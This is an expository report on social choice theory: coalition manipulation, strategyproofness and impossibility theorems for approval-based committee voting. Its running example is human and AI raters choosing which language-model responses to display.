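# Coalition manipulation when raters choose a set of model responses by approval voting

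## What is being chosen, and what counts as manipulation by a group?

In approval voting, each person marks every option she finds acceptable, without ranking them. When a group has to choose a fixed number of options, a rule turns the ballots into a set of that size. Voting theorists call this set a committee, since the usual example is a council. The American Mathematical Society and the Game Theory Society both use approval voting for council elections (Caragiannis, LeGrand and colleagues, 2024, *An impossibility result for strongly group-strategyproof multi-winner approval-based voting*). The theory also applies when the options are a language model's answers to a prompt and the voters are the people or other models who judge them.

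The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, proved in the 1970s, applies to elections in which voters rank three or more options and one option wins. It shows that under any rule that is not a dictatorship and allows every option to win, a voter can sometimes get a better result by voting dishonestly. Approval ballots offer a way around the theorem for a voter acting alone. It is harder to say whether they also protect against several voters who coordinate dishonest votes, and the answer depends on what counts as successful manipulation.

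Here, a *rater* is a person or system that casts a ballot, and a *response* is a candidate output that the voting rule may choose.

### Where raters approve sets of responses

Researchers already use approval voting to choose sets of model outputs. *HybridQuestion* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used it in compiling lists of the year's main scientific breakthroughs and the next year's big questions. For each list, six language models wrote 100 candidates apiece, then each cast 100 approval votes over the pooled 600. The top 100 went on to a round in which 30 human voters at graduate-student level and 70 AI agents approved as many candidates as they thought viable. All votes counted equally, and the 30 candidates with the most approvals remained.

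Researchers have also proposed using committee elections to summarize public opinion. In *Generative Social Choice*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) treat every statement a language model could write on an issue as a candidate, and look for a slate that represents the participants proportionally. An earlier pilot in this line of work produced a slate of five statements on chatbot personalization. The 2025 paper replaces the fixed number of statements with a limit on total length. The fixed-number version remains almost entirely an academic pursuit, according to *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026).

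Ballots can come from AI agents as well as people. In *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (2026), each agent in a group receives the solutions the agents have proposed, approves any number of them, and replies with only their numbers.

To collect preference data for training, annotators are typically shown at most four responses and pick the one they prefer, rather than approving several (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*). Other related schemes change the ballot or the outcome. In *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026), a jury of reward models (models trained to predict what particular people like) ranks candidate outputs, and a voting rule picks a single winner. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) selects a top group of fixed size, but the members are whole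 models and the input is pairwise comparisons. Results about approval ballots do not automatically apply to these cases.

### One prompt, six responses, seven raters

Suppose the prompt is "Explain to a ten-year-old why the sky is blue." A model has written six responses, and a product team wants to display two of them side by side. Seven raters read all six and approve as follows.

| Response | Content | Raters who approve it | Approvals |
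| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a | a plain account in four sentences | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 5 |
| b | the same account as a bedtime story | 1, 2, 3 | 3 |
| c | the same account as questions and answers | 4, 5 | 2 |
| d | an experiment with a torch and milky water | 6, 7 | 2 |
| e | a longer text about wavelengths | 7 | 1 |
| f | a wrong answer: the sky reflects the sea | none | 0 |

There are n raters, m responses and k places, and here n = 7, m = 6 and k = 2. An *approval ballot* is the set of responses that a rater marks. P(i) is the set that rater i truly approves. For example, P(1) is {a, b} and P(7) is {d, e}. The profile P is the list of all these sets. A *committee* is any set of exactly k responses, so there are 15 possible committees here. A rule f takes a list of ballots, such as P, and returns one committee, f(P). To always return exactly one, it needs a fixed order for breaking ties.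 Here the order is alphabetical, so {a, b} beats {a, d} if the two tie.

One of the two most important committee rules is *approval voting* (AV), which selects the k responses with the most approvals. In the example, these are a, with five approvals, and b, with three.

*Proportional approval voting*, or PAV, goes back to Thorvald Thiele in the 1890s and builds in diminishing returns. A rater's first approved response in the committee adds 1 to the committee's score, her second adds 1/2, her third 1/3, and so on. Peters (2021), in *Proportionality and Strategyproofness in Multiwinner Elections*, writes the score of a committee W as the sum, over all raters i, of 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/r, where r is the number of responses in W that rater i approves. PAV returns the committee with the highest sum. The four best committees in the example compare like this:

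| Committee | Approved responses for each of raters 1–3 | For each of raters 4–5 | For rater 6 | For rater 7 | Total | PAV score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a, b | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 6.5 |
| a, c | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 6 |
| a, d | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| a, e | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 6 |

No other committee has a PAV score above 5. AV picks the committee with the most total approvals, {a, b}, which leaves raters 6 and 7 with no response they approve. PAV picks {a, d}, which gives each of the seven raters exactly one response she approves. b's three supporters already have a, so adding b raises the PAV score by only 3 × 1/2 = 1.5, while adding d raises it by 2.

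### When is one committee better than another for a rater?

A ballot records which responses a rater accepts, but not how she compares sets of responses such as {a, d} and {b, c}. Without a way to compare sets, we can't define what it means for her to gain by lying. Peters discusses several ways to derive such a comparison from a ballot.

The simplest way for rater i to compare committees is to count the responses each contains from P(i). Rater i prefers the committee W with the larger |W ∩ P(i)|. For rater 1, the count is 2 for {a, b}, 1 for {a, d} and 0 for {d, e}.

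Another way takes the blanks on the ballot seriously as well. If leaving e unmarked means that the rater wants e kept out, then a committee disappoints her both when it lacks something she approves and when it contains something she does not. The number of such disagreements is the Hamming distance between the committee and her approved set, and she prefers a smaller one. Caragiannis and his co-authors write it as

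d(W, P(i)) = |W| + |P(i)| − 2|W ∩ P(i)|.

The two comparisons always agree when the committee size is fixed. Every committee has |W| = k, and |P(i)| is the same whichever committee wins, so each additional approved response in the committee reduces the distance by two. For rater 1, the distances to {a, b}, {a, d} and {d, e} are 0, 2 and 4.

The agreement depends on k being fixed. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) studies which options a society should accept, with model responses as one motivating case. The accepted set can contain any number of options, from none to all. Suppose rater 1 could get either {a} or {a, b, c, d}. By the number of approved responses, she prefers the larger set, 2 to 1. By Hamming distance, she prefers {a}, which differs from her ballot on one response, while the larger set differs on two.

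Both comparisons treat all approved responses as equally good, which may be wrong. A rater who approves a, b and c might prefer getting only a to getting both b and c. The superset comparison allows for this by calling one committee better than another only if it contains every approved response the other does, and at least one more. So {a, b} beats {a, d} for rater 1, but {a, d} and {b, d} are incomparable. Every gain in the superset sense is also a gain by counting, but the reverse isn't always true. A rule that is safe from manipulation by counting is therefore also safe in the superset sense, and an impossibility result proved with supersets is stronger than one proved with counting because it assumes less.

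The definitions below make the usual assumption of *approval preferences*, which means that a rater cares only about how many of the responses she truly approves are in the committee. This assumption suits a set that will be displayed better than a shortlist from which somebody will choose again. *Shortlisting* (Elkind, Han and Xia, 2026) counts the outputs that a model puts before human raters during training as a shortlist, and warns against judging a shortlist as a final committee. In its example, four agents each have a different favourite among projects A to D, and all four rank E second. A shortlist of the four favourites looks fair, but it excludes E, which should be in the final pair by the same standard of fairness. Raters who look ahead to the later choice may want something other than as many approved responses as possible on the shortlist.

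### Four kinds of resistance

A rule is *strategyproof* if no single rater can get a committee she prefers by misreporting. In symbols, |f(P′) ∩ P(i)| ≤ |f(P) ∩ P(i)| for any profile P, any rater i, and any list of ballots P′ that differs from P only in i's ballot.

PAV fails this test in the example. If rater 1 hides her approval of a and marks only b, then {a, b} and {a, d} tie at 6, the alphabetical order picks {a, b}, and she gets two responses she likes instead of one. A rater can also gain without a tie. In an example from Peters with k = 3, three raters approve {a, b, c} and two approve {a, b, d}. PAV selects {a, b, c}, but if one of the last two raters marks only d, {a, b, d} wins without a tie. Under AV, a lone rater cannot gain this way.

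Let a coalition S be any set of raters, and let P′ now differ from P only in the ballots of members of S. A rule is *weakly group-strategyproof* if no coalition can misreport so that every member is strictly better off. PAV fails this condition too. If raters 1 and 2 both mark only b, the committee {a, b} scores 5.5 and the next-best committees score 5, so each of the two raters goes from one approved response to two, this time without relying on the tie-breaking order.

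A rule is *strongly group-strategyproof* if no coalition can misreport so that one member is better off and no member is worse off. Caragiannis and his co-authors have in mind raters who change their ballots to help somebody else, without necessarily gaining anything themselves. Raters 4 and 5 could be such helpers. They truly approve a and c, so {a, d} and {a, b} are worth the same to them, one response each. If they falsely add b to their ballots, PAV's scores become 7.5 for {a, b} and 7 for {a, d}, and rater 1 gets her preferred committee at no cost to them. The coalition of raters 1, 4 and 5 therefore counts against strong group-strategyproofness but not against the weak kind, because two of its three members gain nothing. (The same two helpers could tip AV in the other direction, by approving d.)

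The difference between "weakly" and "strongly" matters because raters with approval preferences are often indifferent between committees. If they never were, any change of committee that left nobody in the coalition worse off would make all of them better off, and the two definitions would coincide. But of the 15 committees in the example, one is worth 2 to rater 1, eight are worth 1 and six are worth 0. Raters can therefore often help others in a coalition without gaining or losing anything themselves.

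The remaining notion comes from game theory. Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston (1987), in *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria I*, considered players who can talk freely beforehand but cannot make binding agreements. A joint plan is then a threat only if its members will stick to it. Moreno and Wooders (1996), in *Coalition-Proof Equilibrium*, set out the test for this, starting from the smallest groups. Any deviation by one player is self-enforcing. A deviation by a larger group is self-enforcing if no smaller group within it has a further self-enforcing deviation that makes every member of the smaller group better off.

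A rule is then *coalition-proof* if, whatever the raters truly approve, no coalition has a self-enforcing deviation from honest ballots that makes every member strictly better off. An agreement between two raters to cast false ballots does not count against the rule if one of them would do even better by breaking the agreement. The plan of raters 1 and 2 under PAV does count, because both get everything they approve and so neither has a reason to break it.

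People also use "coalition-proof" loosely, for a rule that resists groups in any of the senses above, so whether a rule qualifies can depend on which sense is meant. Peleg and Sudhölter (1999) give an example in *Single-peakedness and coalition-proofness*. Three people vote on three proposals, and a proposal passes with two yes votes. Each person values a different proposal at 4 and the other two at −1 and −2. If everyone votes honestly, each proposal gets one yes, nothing passes, and everyone gets 0. If all three vote yes on everything, everything passes and each gets 4 − 1 − 2 = 1. All three gain by voting dishonestly together, so the majority rule is not weakly group-strategyproof.

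But the three-way deal is not self-enforcing. The third person's proposal takes 2 points from each of the other two, and once she has voted yes on every proposal, those two can vote hers down and end up with 3 points each. Neither of them can then do better alone. Peleg and Sudhölter prove that majority rule, along with a family of similar rules, is coalition-proof in the strict sense. Their setting has no fixed number of winners, so the theorem does not by itself cover the choice of k responses.

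The four properties can be ordered by strength. Strong group-strategyproofness implies the weak kind, since a deviation that benefits every member of a coalition also benefits at least one and harms none. Weak group-strategyproofness implies coalition-proofness, because if no coalition can make all its members better off, none can do so with a self-enforcing plan. Coalition-proofness implies strategyproofness, because a lone rater has no partner who could break her plan, so any profitable lie she tells is self-enforcing. The converses do not hold in general, so a proof that no reasonable rule is strongly group-strategyproof would leave open whether some rule meets one of the weaker standards.

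## What does the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem establish?

Strategyproofness is the weakest of these four standards, and it is already very hard to meet when raters rank the responses and a single response wins. Suppose each rater submits a strict ranking of all m responses, from best to worst with no ties, and a rule f turns the list P of rankings into one winner, f(P). A rater gains from a false ranking if it gets her a winner she truly ranks higher. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and the economist Mark Satterthwaite, two years later, independently proved the following:

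> If there are at least three responses and raters may submit any strict ranking, then every strategyproof rule under which each response can win is a dictatorship.

In a dictatorship, one fixed rater's top response wins whatever the others submit. Requiring that every response can win excludes rules that ignore some responses, but the theorem holds under a weaker condition. If at least three responses can win, a strategyproof rule must always pick one fixed rater's favourite among the responses that can win.

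### A manipulation of Borda's rule

Under Borda's rule with four responses, a rater's ranking gives 3 points to her first choice, 2 to her second, 1 to her third and 0 to her last. The response with the most points wins. Suppose five raters rank responses a to d from the earlier example, and the product team will display only one. Raters 1, 2 and 3 rank them a, b, c, d. Raters 4 and 5 rank them b, a, c, d. Rater 5 considers submitting b, c, d, a instead.

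| Response | Points from raters 1–3 | From rater 4 | From rater 5, honest | Total | From rater 5, lying | New total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a | 9 | 2 | 2 | 13 | 0 | 11 |
| b | 6 | 3 | 3 | 12 | 3 | 12 |
| c | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 6 |
| d | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If rater 5 is honest, a wins by a point, but if she moves a from second place to last, her true favourite, b, wins. The Chevalier de Borda, who promoted the rule in the 18th century, knew about the problem and wrote that his "scheme is only intended for the honest men" (quoted in Lederer, 2023, *Strategic Manipulation in Social Choice Theory*).

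The theorem shows that no rule, with or without points, removes such opportunities unless it is a dictatorship.

### Why only dictatorships survive

Reny (2001), in *Arrow's theorem and the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem*, gives a short proof. It starts by deriving two properties from strategyproofness.

The first is monotonicity. Suppose a wins, and then some raters change their rankings, but a stays above every response it was above before. Then a still wins. To prove this, change one ranking at a time, and suppose rater i's change makes b win instead of a. Her old ranking must have had a above b, or she would have gained by the change. Her new ranking still has a above b, so a rater whose true ranking is the new one could submit the old one and get a, which she prefers. That contradicts strategyproofness.

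The second property is unanimity, which means that response a wins if everyone ranks it first. Every response can win, so a wins under some list of rankings. If we raise a to the top of every ranking in that list and then rearrange the responses below it in any way, a still wins by monotonicity.

Two facts follow, and the proof uses both:

- If a wins and some raters then swap a with a neighbouring response b, the new winner is a or b. Any other winner x would keep all its comparisons when the raters undid the swap, so x would have won before it too.
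- If everyone ranks c above b, then b cannot win. If it did, it would still win after every rater raised c to the top, and unanimity requires c to win there.

Now suppose every rater ranks a first and b last, so that a wins. We move b up rater 1's ranking one place at a time until it reaches the top, then do the same for rater 2, and so on. While b is below a, monotonicity keeps a as the winner. When b passes a, the winner either stays a or becomes b. Once every rater ranks b first, b wins, so the winner must switch from a to b at some rater, whom we call p. Profiles 1 and 2 in the table show the rankings just before and after the switch, with dots for the remaining responses.

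| Profile | Raters before p | Rater p | Raters after p | Winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | b, a, … | a, b, … | a, …, b | a |
| 2 | b, a, … | b, a, … | a, …, b | b |
| 3 | b, …, a | b, a, … | …, a, b | b |
| 4 | b, …, a | a, b, … | …, a, b | a |
| 5 | …, c, b, a | a, c, b, … | …, c, a, b | a |
| 6 | …, c, b, a | a, c, b, … | …, c, b, a | a |

From profile 2 to profile 3, the other raters move a down, but b keeps its position relative to every other alternative, so b still wins. In profile 4, rater p puts a back above b, so the winner is a or b. If b won, monotonicity would make b win in profile 1 too, but a wins there. So a wins in profile 4.

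Profile 5 adds a third response, c. Every rater ranks a against the other responses as she did in profile 4, so a still wins. In profile 6, the raters after p swap a and b. The winner must be a or b, and it cannot be b because everyone ranks c above b. So a wins even though p ranks it first and every other rater ranks it last.

Any other profile in which p ranks a first is at least as good for a as profile 6, so a wins there too, and p can impose a. By the same argument, every response has some rater who can impose it. This must be the same rater for every response. If one rater could impose a and another could impose b, both responses would have to win when each rater ranked her own response first. Hence p is a dictator.

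Reny notes that Gibbard's proof is less direct because it relies on Arrow's theorem. Kenneth Arrow had shown that a rule for combining rankings into one collective ranking must be dictatorial if it respects unanimous comparisons and ranks any two options without regard to the others. *Arrow and Gibbard-Satterthwaite* (Nipkow, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof that also uses Arrow's theorem.

### Two responses, restricted preferences, lotteries

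The proof needs the third response, c, to get past profile 4. With only two responses, majority vote is strategyproof and has no dictator. A rater's only lie is to vote for the response she likes less, which can never help the one she prefers. A rule that requires two thirds of the votes for one of the responses is also strategyproof for the same reason. A series of two-way votes among three or more responses can be manipulated, because it has at least three possible winners and the theorem therefore applies.

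The proof also assumes that raters can submit any ranking, including the odd ones in profiles 3 to 6. Suppose instead that the responses differ only in length, and each rater has an ideal length and likes a response less the further it is from that ideal in either direction. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. If five raters have ideals of 50, 80, 120, 200 and 400 words, a rule that chooses the median picks 120. The rater who wants 200 words cannot raise the median by asking for 400. If she asks for 50, the median falls to 80, which is worse for her. Restricting raters to approval preferences also lets some rules escape the theorem.

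Another way to avoid manipulation is to use chance. A *random dictatorship* draws one rater at random and selects her top response. A rater's ballot matters only if she is drawn, and then an honest ballot gets her favourite. If all raters are equally likely to be drawn, the rule also treats them alike. But it leaves no room for compromise. Lederer points out that if five raters have five different favourites and all rank the same sixth response second, that response never wins.

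Borda's rule also becomes strategyproof if each response wins with a probability proportional to its points. In the example above, honest rankings give a, b, c and d chances of 13/30, 12/30, 5/30 and 0. Rater 5's lie leaves b's chance at 12/30 and shifts 2/30 from a, her second choice, to c and d, which she likes less. The drawback is that with honest rankings c wins one time in six, although every rater prefers both a and b to it.

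This lottery amounts to drawing a rater and then drawing a response from her ranking, with chances of 3/6, 2/6, 1/6 and 0. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, proved that every strategyproof lottery is a random mixture of rules in which only one rater's ballot counts and rules that can elect only one of two fixed responses.

### Tied winners are not a committee

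A rule might also leave ties unresolved and return a set of winners, from which a chairperson, a coin toss or a further vote later chooses one. Duggan and Schwartz (2000), in *Strategic manipulability without resoluteness or shared beliefs*, observe that ordinary voting rules produce ties, while the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem assumes that they never occur. Raters may also have different beliefs about how a tie will be broken. For example, when the US House of Representatives had to settle the 1824 presidential election, the outcome surprised some voters more than others.

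In a version of the theorem for outcomes that are sets, a lie counts as successful if, whatever chances the rater attaches to the members of the old and new sets, some utilities that fit her ranking make the new set better on average. This happens exactly when either the new set contains a response she ranks above everything in the old one, so an optimist would want the change, or the old set contains a response she ranks below everything in the new one, so a pessimist would.

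For example, suppose the responses with the most first-place votes win. Two raters rank a first, two rank b first, and the fifth ranks c first, a second and b third. If everyone votes honestly, a and b tie. If the fifth rater instead ranks a first, a wins alone, and she no longer risks getting b.

The Duggan–Schwartz theorem shows that, with three or more responses, no rule meets all four of these conditions:

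- No rater ever has a successful lie.
- Every response is among the winners for some list of rankings.
- No rater's top response is always the sole winner.
- There is no tie if all raters submit the same ranking, or if all but one do and she merely swaps the top two.

Without the last condition, a rule could always return every response, or it could return the top choices of raters 1 and 2. The result also depends on the definition of a successful lie. Duggan and Schwartz mention a stricter definition, under which a single set of utilities must make the lie benefit the rater for all possible chances. Under that definition, with three raters and three responses, a rule can meet all four conditions by returning the response that beats each of the others in a majority vote, or all three if no response does.

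A rater has different reasons to care about a set of tied winners than about a committee. Suppose she ranks four responses a, b, c, d, from best to worst. If {a, d} and {b, c} are sets of tied winners, the product team will display only one response from the set. An optimist prefers {a, d} for the chance of a, and a pessimist prefers {b, c} to avoid d. If they are committees, the team will display both responses, so there is no risk to weigh. The rater has to decide whether a and d together are better than b and c together, and her ranking of single responses does not determine the answer.

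The Duggan–Schwartz theorem therefore does not apply to committees. A rule that selects two or more responses violates the fourth condition because it returns several winners even when all raters submit the same ranking. Committee rules need their own impossibility theorems, and so do rules that output a full ranking. For full rankings, *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (2026) proves that with five or more options and an even number of voters, no strategyproof rule both treats all voters alike and respects unanimous comparisons.

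### Changing the ballot does not help

Raters could submit something other than rankings, such as approvals or scores out of ten, or they could vote in several rounds. Gibbard's more general theorem covers all these cases. It applies to any *game form*, meaning a procedure in which each participant chooses an action and the actions together determine the outcome. An action is dominant for a rater if, whatever the others do, no other action gets her a better outcome. A dictator is a rater who can force whichever possible outcome she chooses. Gibbard proved that if a procedure has three or more possible outcomes and no dictator, then some rater, with some preferences, has no dominant action.

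This follows from the theorem for rankings. Suppose a procedure offered a dominant action for every ranking a rater might have. The raters could then give their rankings to a clerk, who would take the dominant action for each of them. Nobody could gain by giving the clerk a false ranking, so this arrangement would be a strategyproof ranking rule.

This rule can produce every outcome the original procedure can. Starting from any actions that lead to outcome x, we can replace each in turn with the dominant action of a rater who ranks x first. The new action must be at least as good for that rater as the old one, so the outcome stays x. With three or more outcomes, the ranking rule must therefore have a dictator. A similar argument shows that the dictator can also force any outcome in the original procedure.

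In approval voting with a single winner, a rater's best ballot can depend on how the others vote. Suppose she ranks c first, b second and a third, and ties go to the alphabetically first response. If the other raters give four approvals each to a and b and one to c, she needs to approve b, since otherwise a wins. If they give four each to b and c and one to a, she needs to approve c and not b, since otherwise b wins. No ballot is right in both situations, so she has to guess what the others will do. She isn't exactly lying in either case, because an approval ballot doesn't record a ranking. She faces this dilemma because she likes b less than c and more than a. It would disappear if she saw each response as simply acceptable or unacceptable, with no preferences within either group.

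### Groups add nothing when every ranking is possible

Dictatorships, the only rules that remain strategyproof under the theorem, are also strongly group-strategyproof. Arribillaga, Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2026) argue in *Obvious group manipulations in voting* that a coalition that changes the winner must include the dictator, who already has her favourite. Any change would therefore make her strictly worse off.

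The four standards are therefore equivalent in this setting when there are three or more possible winners, because only dictatorships meet the weakest standard, and dictatorships also meet the strongest. Any rule that prevents manipulation by every individual therefore also prevents it by every group.

Such a rule can exist only where at least one of the theorem's hypotheses fails. Even then, groups may have no more power to manipulate than individuals do. Arribillaga and colleagues note that with single-peaked preferences, no coalition can manipulate a strategyproof rule in a way that benefits all its members. In the example with lengths, the raters who want 200 and 400 words cannot raise the median together any more than they can alone. Whether approval preferences give the same protection has to be checked separately.

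### How often can raters manipulate, and how easily?

The theorem guarantees only that there is at least one combination of rankings in which a rater can gain by lying. Five raters can rank four responses in 24⁵ ways, or almost eight million, and a rule is manipulable if a lie succeeds in just one of them. Lederer reports that, for several rules, a single voter is unlikely to be able to change the result in her favour when there are many voters.

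Mathematicians have also looked for a minimum frequency that holds for all rules. Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel (2009), in *The Geometry of Manipulation*, consider rules that treat all responses alike, with m ≥ 4 and every list of rankings equally likely. The share of lists in which some rater can manipulate is at least

ε² / (10⁴ · n³ · m³⁰),

where ε is the share of lists on which the rule differs from the nearest dictatorship. For five raters and four responses, this is less than 10⁻²⁴, far below the one in eight million that the original theorem already guarantees. The formula becomes useful with many raters. The number of possible lists grows exponentially with n, so one manipulable list soon becomes a negligible share, while the new bound shrinks only with the cube of n.

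*A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality* (2011) extends the result to rules that favour some responses, and to three or more responses, with an even smaller bound. These results bear on the idea, from computer science, of choosing a rule that makes successful lies hard to compute, even though they exist. If manipulable lists are not too rare, and random changes to a ranking succeed often enough, a rater can find a successful lie by trying many changes. Isaksson and colleagues conclude that computational difficulty cannot hide manipulation completely. But real raters' rankings resemble one another much more than random ones do, so none of these bounds predicts how often manipulation is possible in practice.

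A rater also needs information about the other votes. Rater 5's lie under Borda's rule works because a leads b by a single point, and she has to know or guess that. Arribillaga and colleagues study *obvious* group manipulations, which a coalition can recognise as worthwhile without knowing how anyone else will vote. Suppose there are 100 raters, the response with the most first places wins, and ties go to the alphabetically first response. Fifty raters rank c last, with 25 preferring a and 25 preferring b. If they vote honestly, c can win with the other 50 votes. If they all back b, c can at most tie with b and lose the tie-break, so their worst outcome is impossible. Under this rule, no coalition of fewer than half the raters has an obvious manipulation.

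## Does the theorem extend to choosing a set of fixed size?

There are six possible committees of two responses chosen from four. If we treat each committee as a single option and let raters rank the six in any way, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies that every strategyproof rule under which all six can win is a dictatorship.

But raters have reasons for ranking some committees above others. Suppose a rater likes a best, then b, then c, then d. She could not reasonably rank {c, d} above {a, b}, as Campbell and Kelly (2002) point out in *A leximin characterization of strategy-proof and non-resolute social choice procedures*. The theorem does not apply to single-peaked preferences because they exclude enough rankings, so perhaps it does not apply to reasonable preferences over committees either.

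The literature uses two main assumptions. Preferences are *additive* if each response has a positive or negative value for the rater and she compares sets by adding up the values. If her preferences are additive, the rater above puts {a, b} first, {a, c} second, {b, d} fifth and {c, d} last. Only the order of {a, d} and {b, c} depends on the exact values. Each of the 24 ways to order four responses therefore allows two rankings of the six sets, so only 48 of the 720 conceivable rankings are possible.

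Preferences are *separable* if each response is either good or bad for the rater, so that adding a good one always improves a set and adding a bad one always makes it worse. Additive preferences are always separable, but separable preferences need not be additive. In the example about the blue sky, a rater might prefer the plain account a to the experiment d if she could have only one. But if the set already contains b, which gives the same account in story form, she might prefer to add d. No fixed values for a and d can produce both choices.

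### One vote per response

If a set of any size can win, separable preferences are enough to escape the theorem. The rule can hold a separate yes-or-no vote on each response. In *Voting by Committees*, Barberà, Sonnenschein and Zhou (1991) give each response its own list of winning coalitions, which are groups of raters whose support is enough to include it. A winning coalition must remain winning when more raters join. (The "committees" in the title are these coalitions, whereas this report uses the word for sets of responses.) One response might need a majority, another a two-thirds majority, and another the support of rater 4.

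If the product team displays every response with at least two approvals, the seven raters' ballots select a, b, c and d, but with a threshold of four they select only a. A rater's vote on b affects only whether b is displayed, and a yes can only help b. If her preferences are separable, she knows whether she wants b without knowing what else will win, so she has no reason to lie.

Barberà, Sonnenschein and Zhou proved that these are the only strategyproof rules when every set can win and raters may have any separable preferences. Under such a rule, no single rater can gain by misreporting their preferences, but a group still might. In Peleg and Sudhölter's example, three proposals are each decided by majority vote, and three people gain by all voting yes on every proposal.

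With a limit on size, the votes on different responses are no longer independent, because voting for one response can prevent a rater from voting for another. *Voting by Committees under Constraints* (Barberà, Massó and Neme, 2005) illustrates this with two responses, x and y, of which at most one may win. Three raters each name their best allowed set, and a response needs all three votes. Raters 2 and 3 name {y}. Rater 1 would like both responses, but she prefers x if she can have only one. If she honestly names {x}, neither response gets three votes and nothing wins. If she names {y} instead, y wins, which she prefers to nothing.

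### Which decisions can a rule separate?

Under some constraints, a rule can still split the decision into independent parts. Barberà, Massó and Neme work out how far it can be split for any list of feasible sets. For a group B of responses, an *active component* consists of all the responses in B that belong to a given feasible set. B is a *section* if every active component of B can be combined with exactly the same choices from outside B. A rule can then decide what to take from B independently of the other responses.

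Suppose the product team always displays a, never displays b or f, and may include or omit c. It displays the longer text e only with the experiment d, because the text refers to the experiment. The six feasible sets are {a}, {a, c}, {a, d}, {a, c, d}, {a, d, e} and {a, c, d, e}.

| Section | Active components | Strategyproof ways to decide, with additive preferences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| {a} | {a} | none needed |
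| {c} | ∅, {c} | any vote with winning coalitions |
| {d, e} | ∅, {d}, {d, e} | one rater decides |

The responses d and e belong to the same section because a set that contains e must also contain d, while a set without e may contain d or not. The finest division into sections, here {a}, {c} and {d, e}, is called the *minimal Cartesian decomposition*. Every list of feasible sets has exactly one such decomposition.

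Theorem 1 of the 2005 paper covers additive preferences. Every strategyproof rule asks raters for their best feasible sets and decides each response by winning coalitions. What those coalitions may look like depends on the section:

- If a section has three or more active components, one rater decides the whole section.
- If it has two, all responses in the same component need the same winning coalitions. Responses in opposite components need mutually exclusive ones: if a coalition can carry a response in one component, the remaining raters cannot carry a response in the other.

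Any rule that meets these conditions is strategyproof. Different sections may have different dictators, and a section with two components needs no dictator. In the example, rater 1 could decide on d and e while a majority decides on c.

Theorem 2 covers separable preferences and is much more restrictive. If there are three or more feasible sets, either one rater dictates the whole outcome or every section consists of a single response. The sky example has a section of two responses, so under Theorem 2 one rater must dictate the whole outcome.

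For example, suppose that rater 1 decides on d and e, while c is displayed only if every rater approves it. Rater 1 likes c and e but dislikes d. If c is displayed, she would accept d to get e. Without c, she would rather have neither d nor e. Her honest ballot is her best feasible set, {a, c, d, e}. But rater 2 votes against c, so the outcome is {a, d, e}. Rater 1 prefers {a} to this outcome, and she could have obtained it by submitting {a} as her ballot. An additive rater never faces this problem, because c doesn't affect the combined value she places on d and e.

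### Exactly k out of m

Suppose the feasible sets are all committees of exactly k responses, where m is at least 3 and k is between 1 and m − 1. We can use Theorem 1 to answer the question for this case once we know the sections.

If a group B contains some but not all of the responses, we can choose a response x in B and a response y outside it. Some committee W contains x but not y, because every committee has at least one place and leaves out at least one response. Replacing x with y in W gives another committee, W′.

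If B were a section, we could combine the part of W inside B with the part of W′ outside B. But W′ has one more response outside B than W does, so the combined set has

|W ∩ B| + |W′ \ B| = |W ∩ B| + |W \ B| + 1 = k + 1

responses, one more than the rule allows. For example, let k = 2, B = {a, b} and W = {a, c}, and replace a by d to get W′ = {c, d}. The combination is {a, c, d}.

So B is not a section, and the only section is the full set of responses. Its active components are the committees themselves. There are at least m of them, and m is at least 3, so one rater must decide the whole section:

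If every set of exactly k responses can win and raters may have any additive preferences, a strategyproof rule always selects the k favourite responses of one fixed rater.

When k = 1, this is the original theorem, because suitable values for single responses can produce any ranking. Barberà, Massó and Neme derive the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from their own in this way, although their proof also relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem.

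For larger k, additive preferences restrict how raters can rank sets, but they leave enough freedom for the theorem to apply. The proof of Theorem 1 uses a *free triple*, meaning three feasible sets that raters can put at the top of their rankings in any order. Suppose there are four responses and two places, and every rater values a far above b, c and d. Each rater's three best sets are then {a, b}, {a, c} and {a, d}, in an order that depends only on how she ranks b, c and d. Filling the second place is therefore an ordinary election among these three responses, and all six rankings of them are possible.

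Suppose each of five raters names her best pair, and the two responses with the most votes win. Two raters name {a, b} and two name {a, c}. The fifth rater's best pair is {a, d}, and she ranks c above b. If she votes honestly, b and c tie for second place, and b wins the tie alphabetically. If she names {a, c} instead, second place goes to c, which she prefers to b.

A free triple exists for every k. If the committee leaves out at least two responses, a free triple arises when all raters place very high values on the same k − 1 responses, so that three others are candidates for the last place. If it leaves out only one, choosing a committee means choosing which response to leave out, and raters can rank those choices in any order.

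Separable preferences make the fixed-size case even simpler. If a rater considers every response good, separability requires only that she prefer a set to any smaller set it contains. No committee contains another of the same size, so all 720 rankings of the six committees are possible again. The original theorem therefore applies directly.

### When some committees can never win

The result assumes that every committee can win. Campbell and Kelly describe a rule that does not meet this assumption and is strategyproof without a dictator. An odd number of raters hold one majority vote between w and x and another between y and z, and the two winners form the committee. The rule cannot select {w, x}, even if all raters rank those two responses above the others. In terms of Theorem 1, {w, x} and {y, z} are two sections with two active components each.

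Such a rule makes sense if the places have different roles. For example, the product team might want one written account and one activity, with two responses of each type to choose from. Ianovski and Wilson (2016) note in *Manipulability of consular election rules* that this exception is limited. If at least five responses can win one of two places, and the rule consists of two separate votes, one vote has three or more options and must have a dictator.

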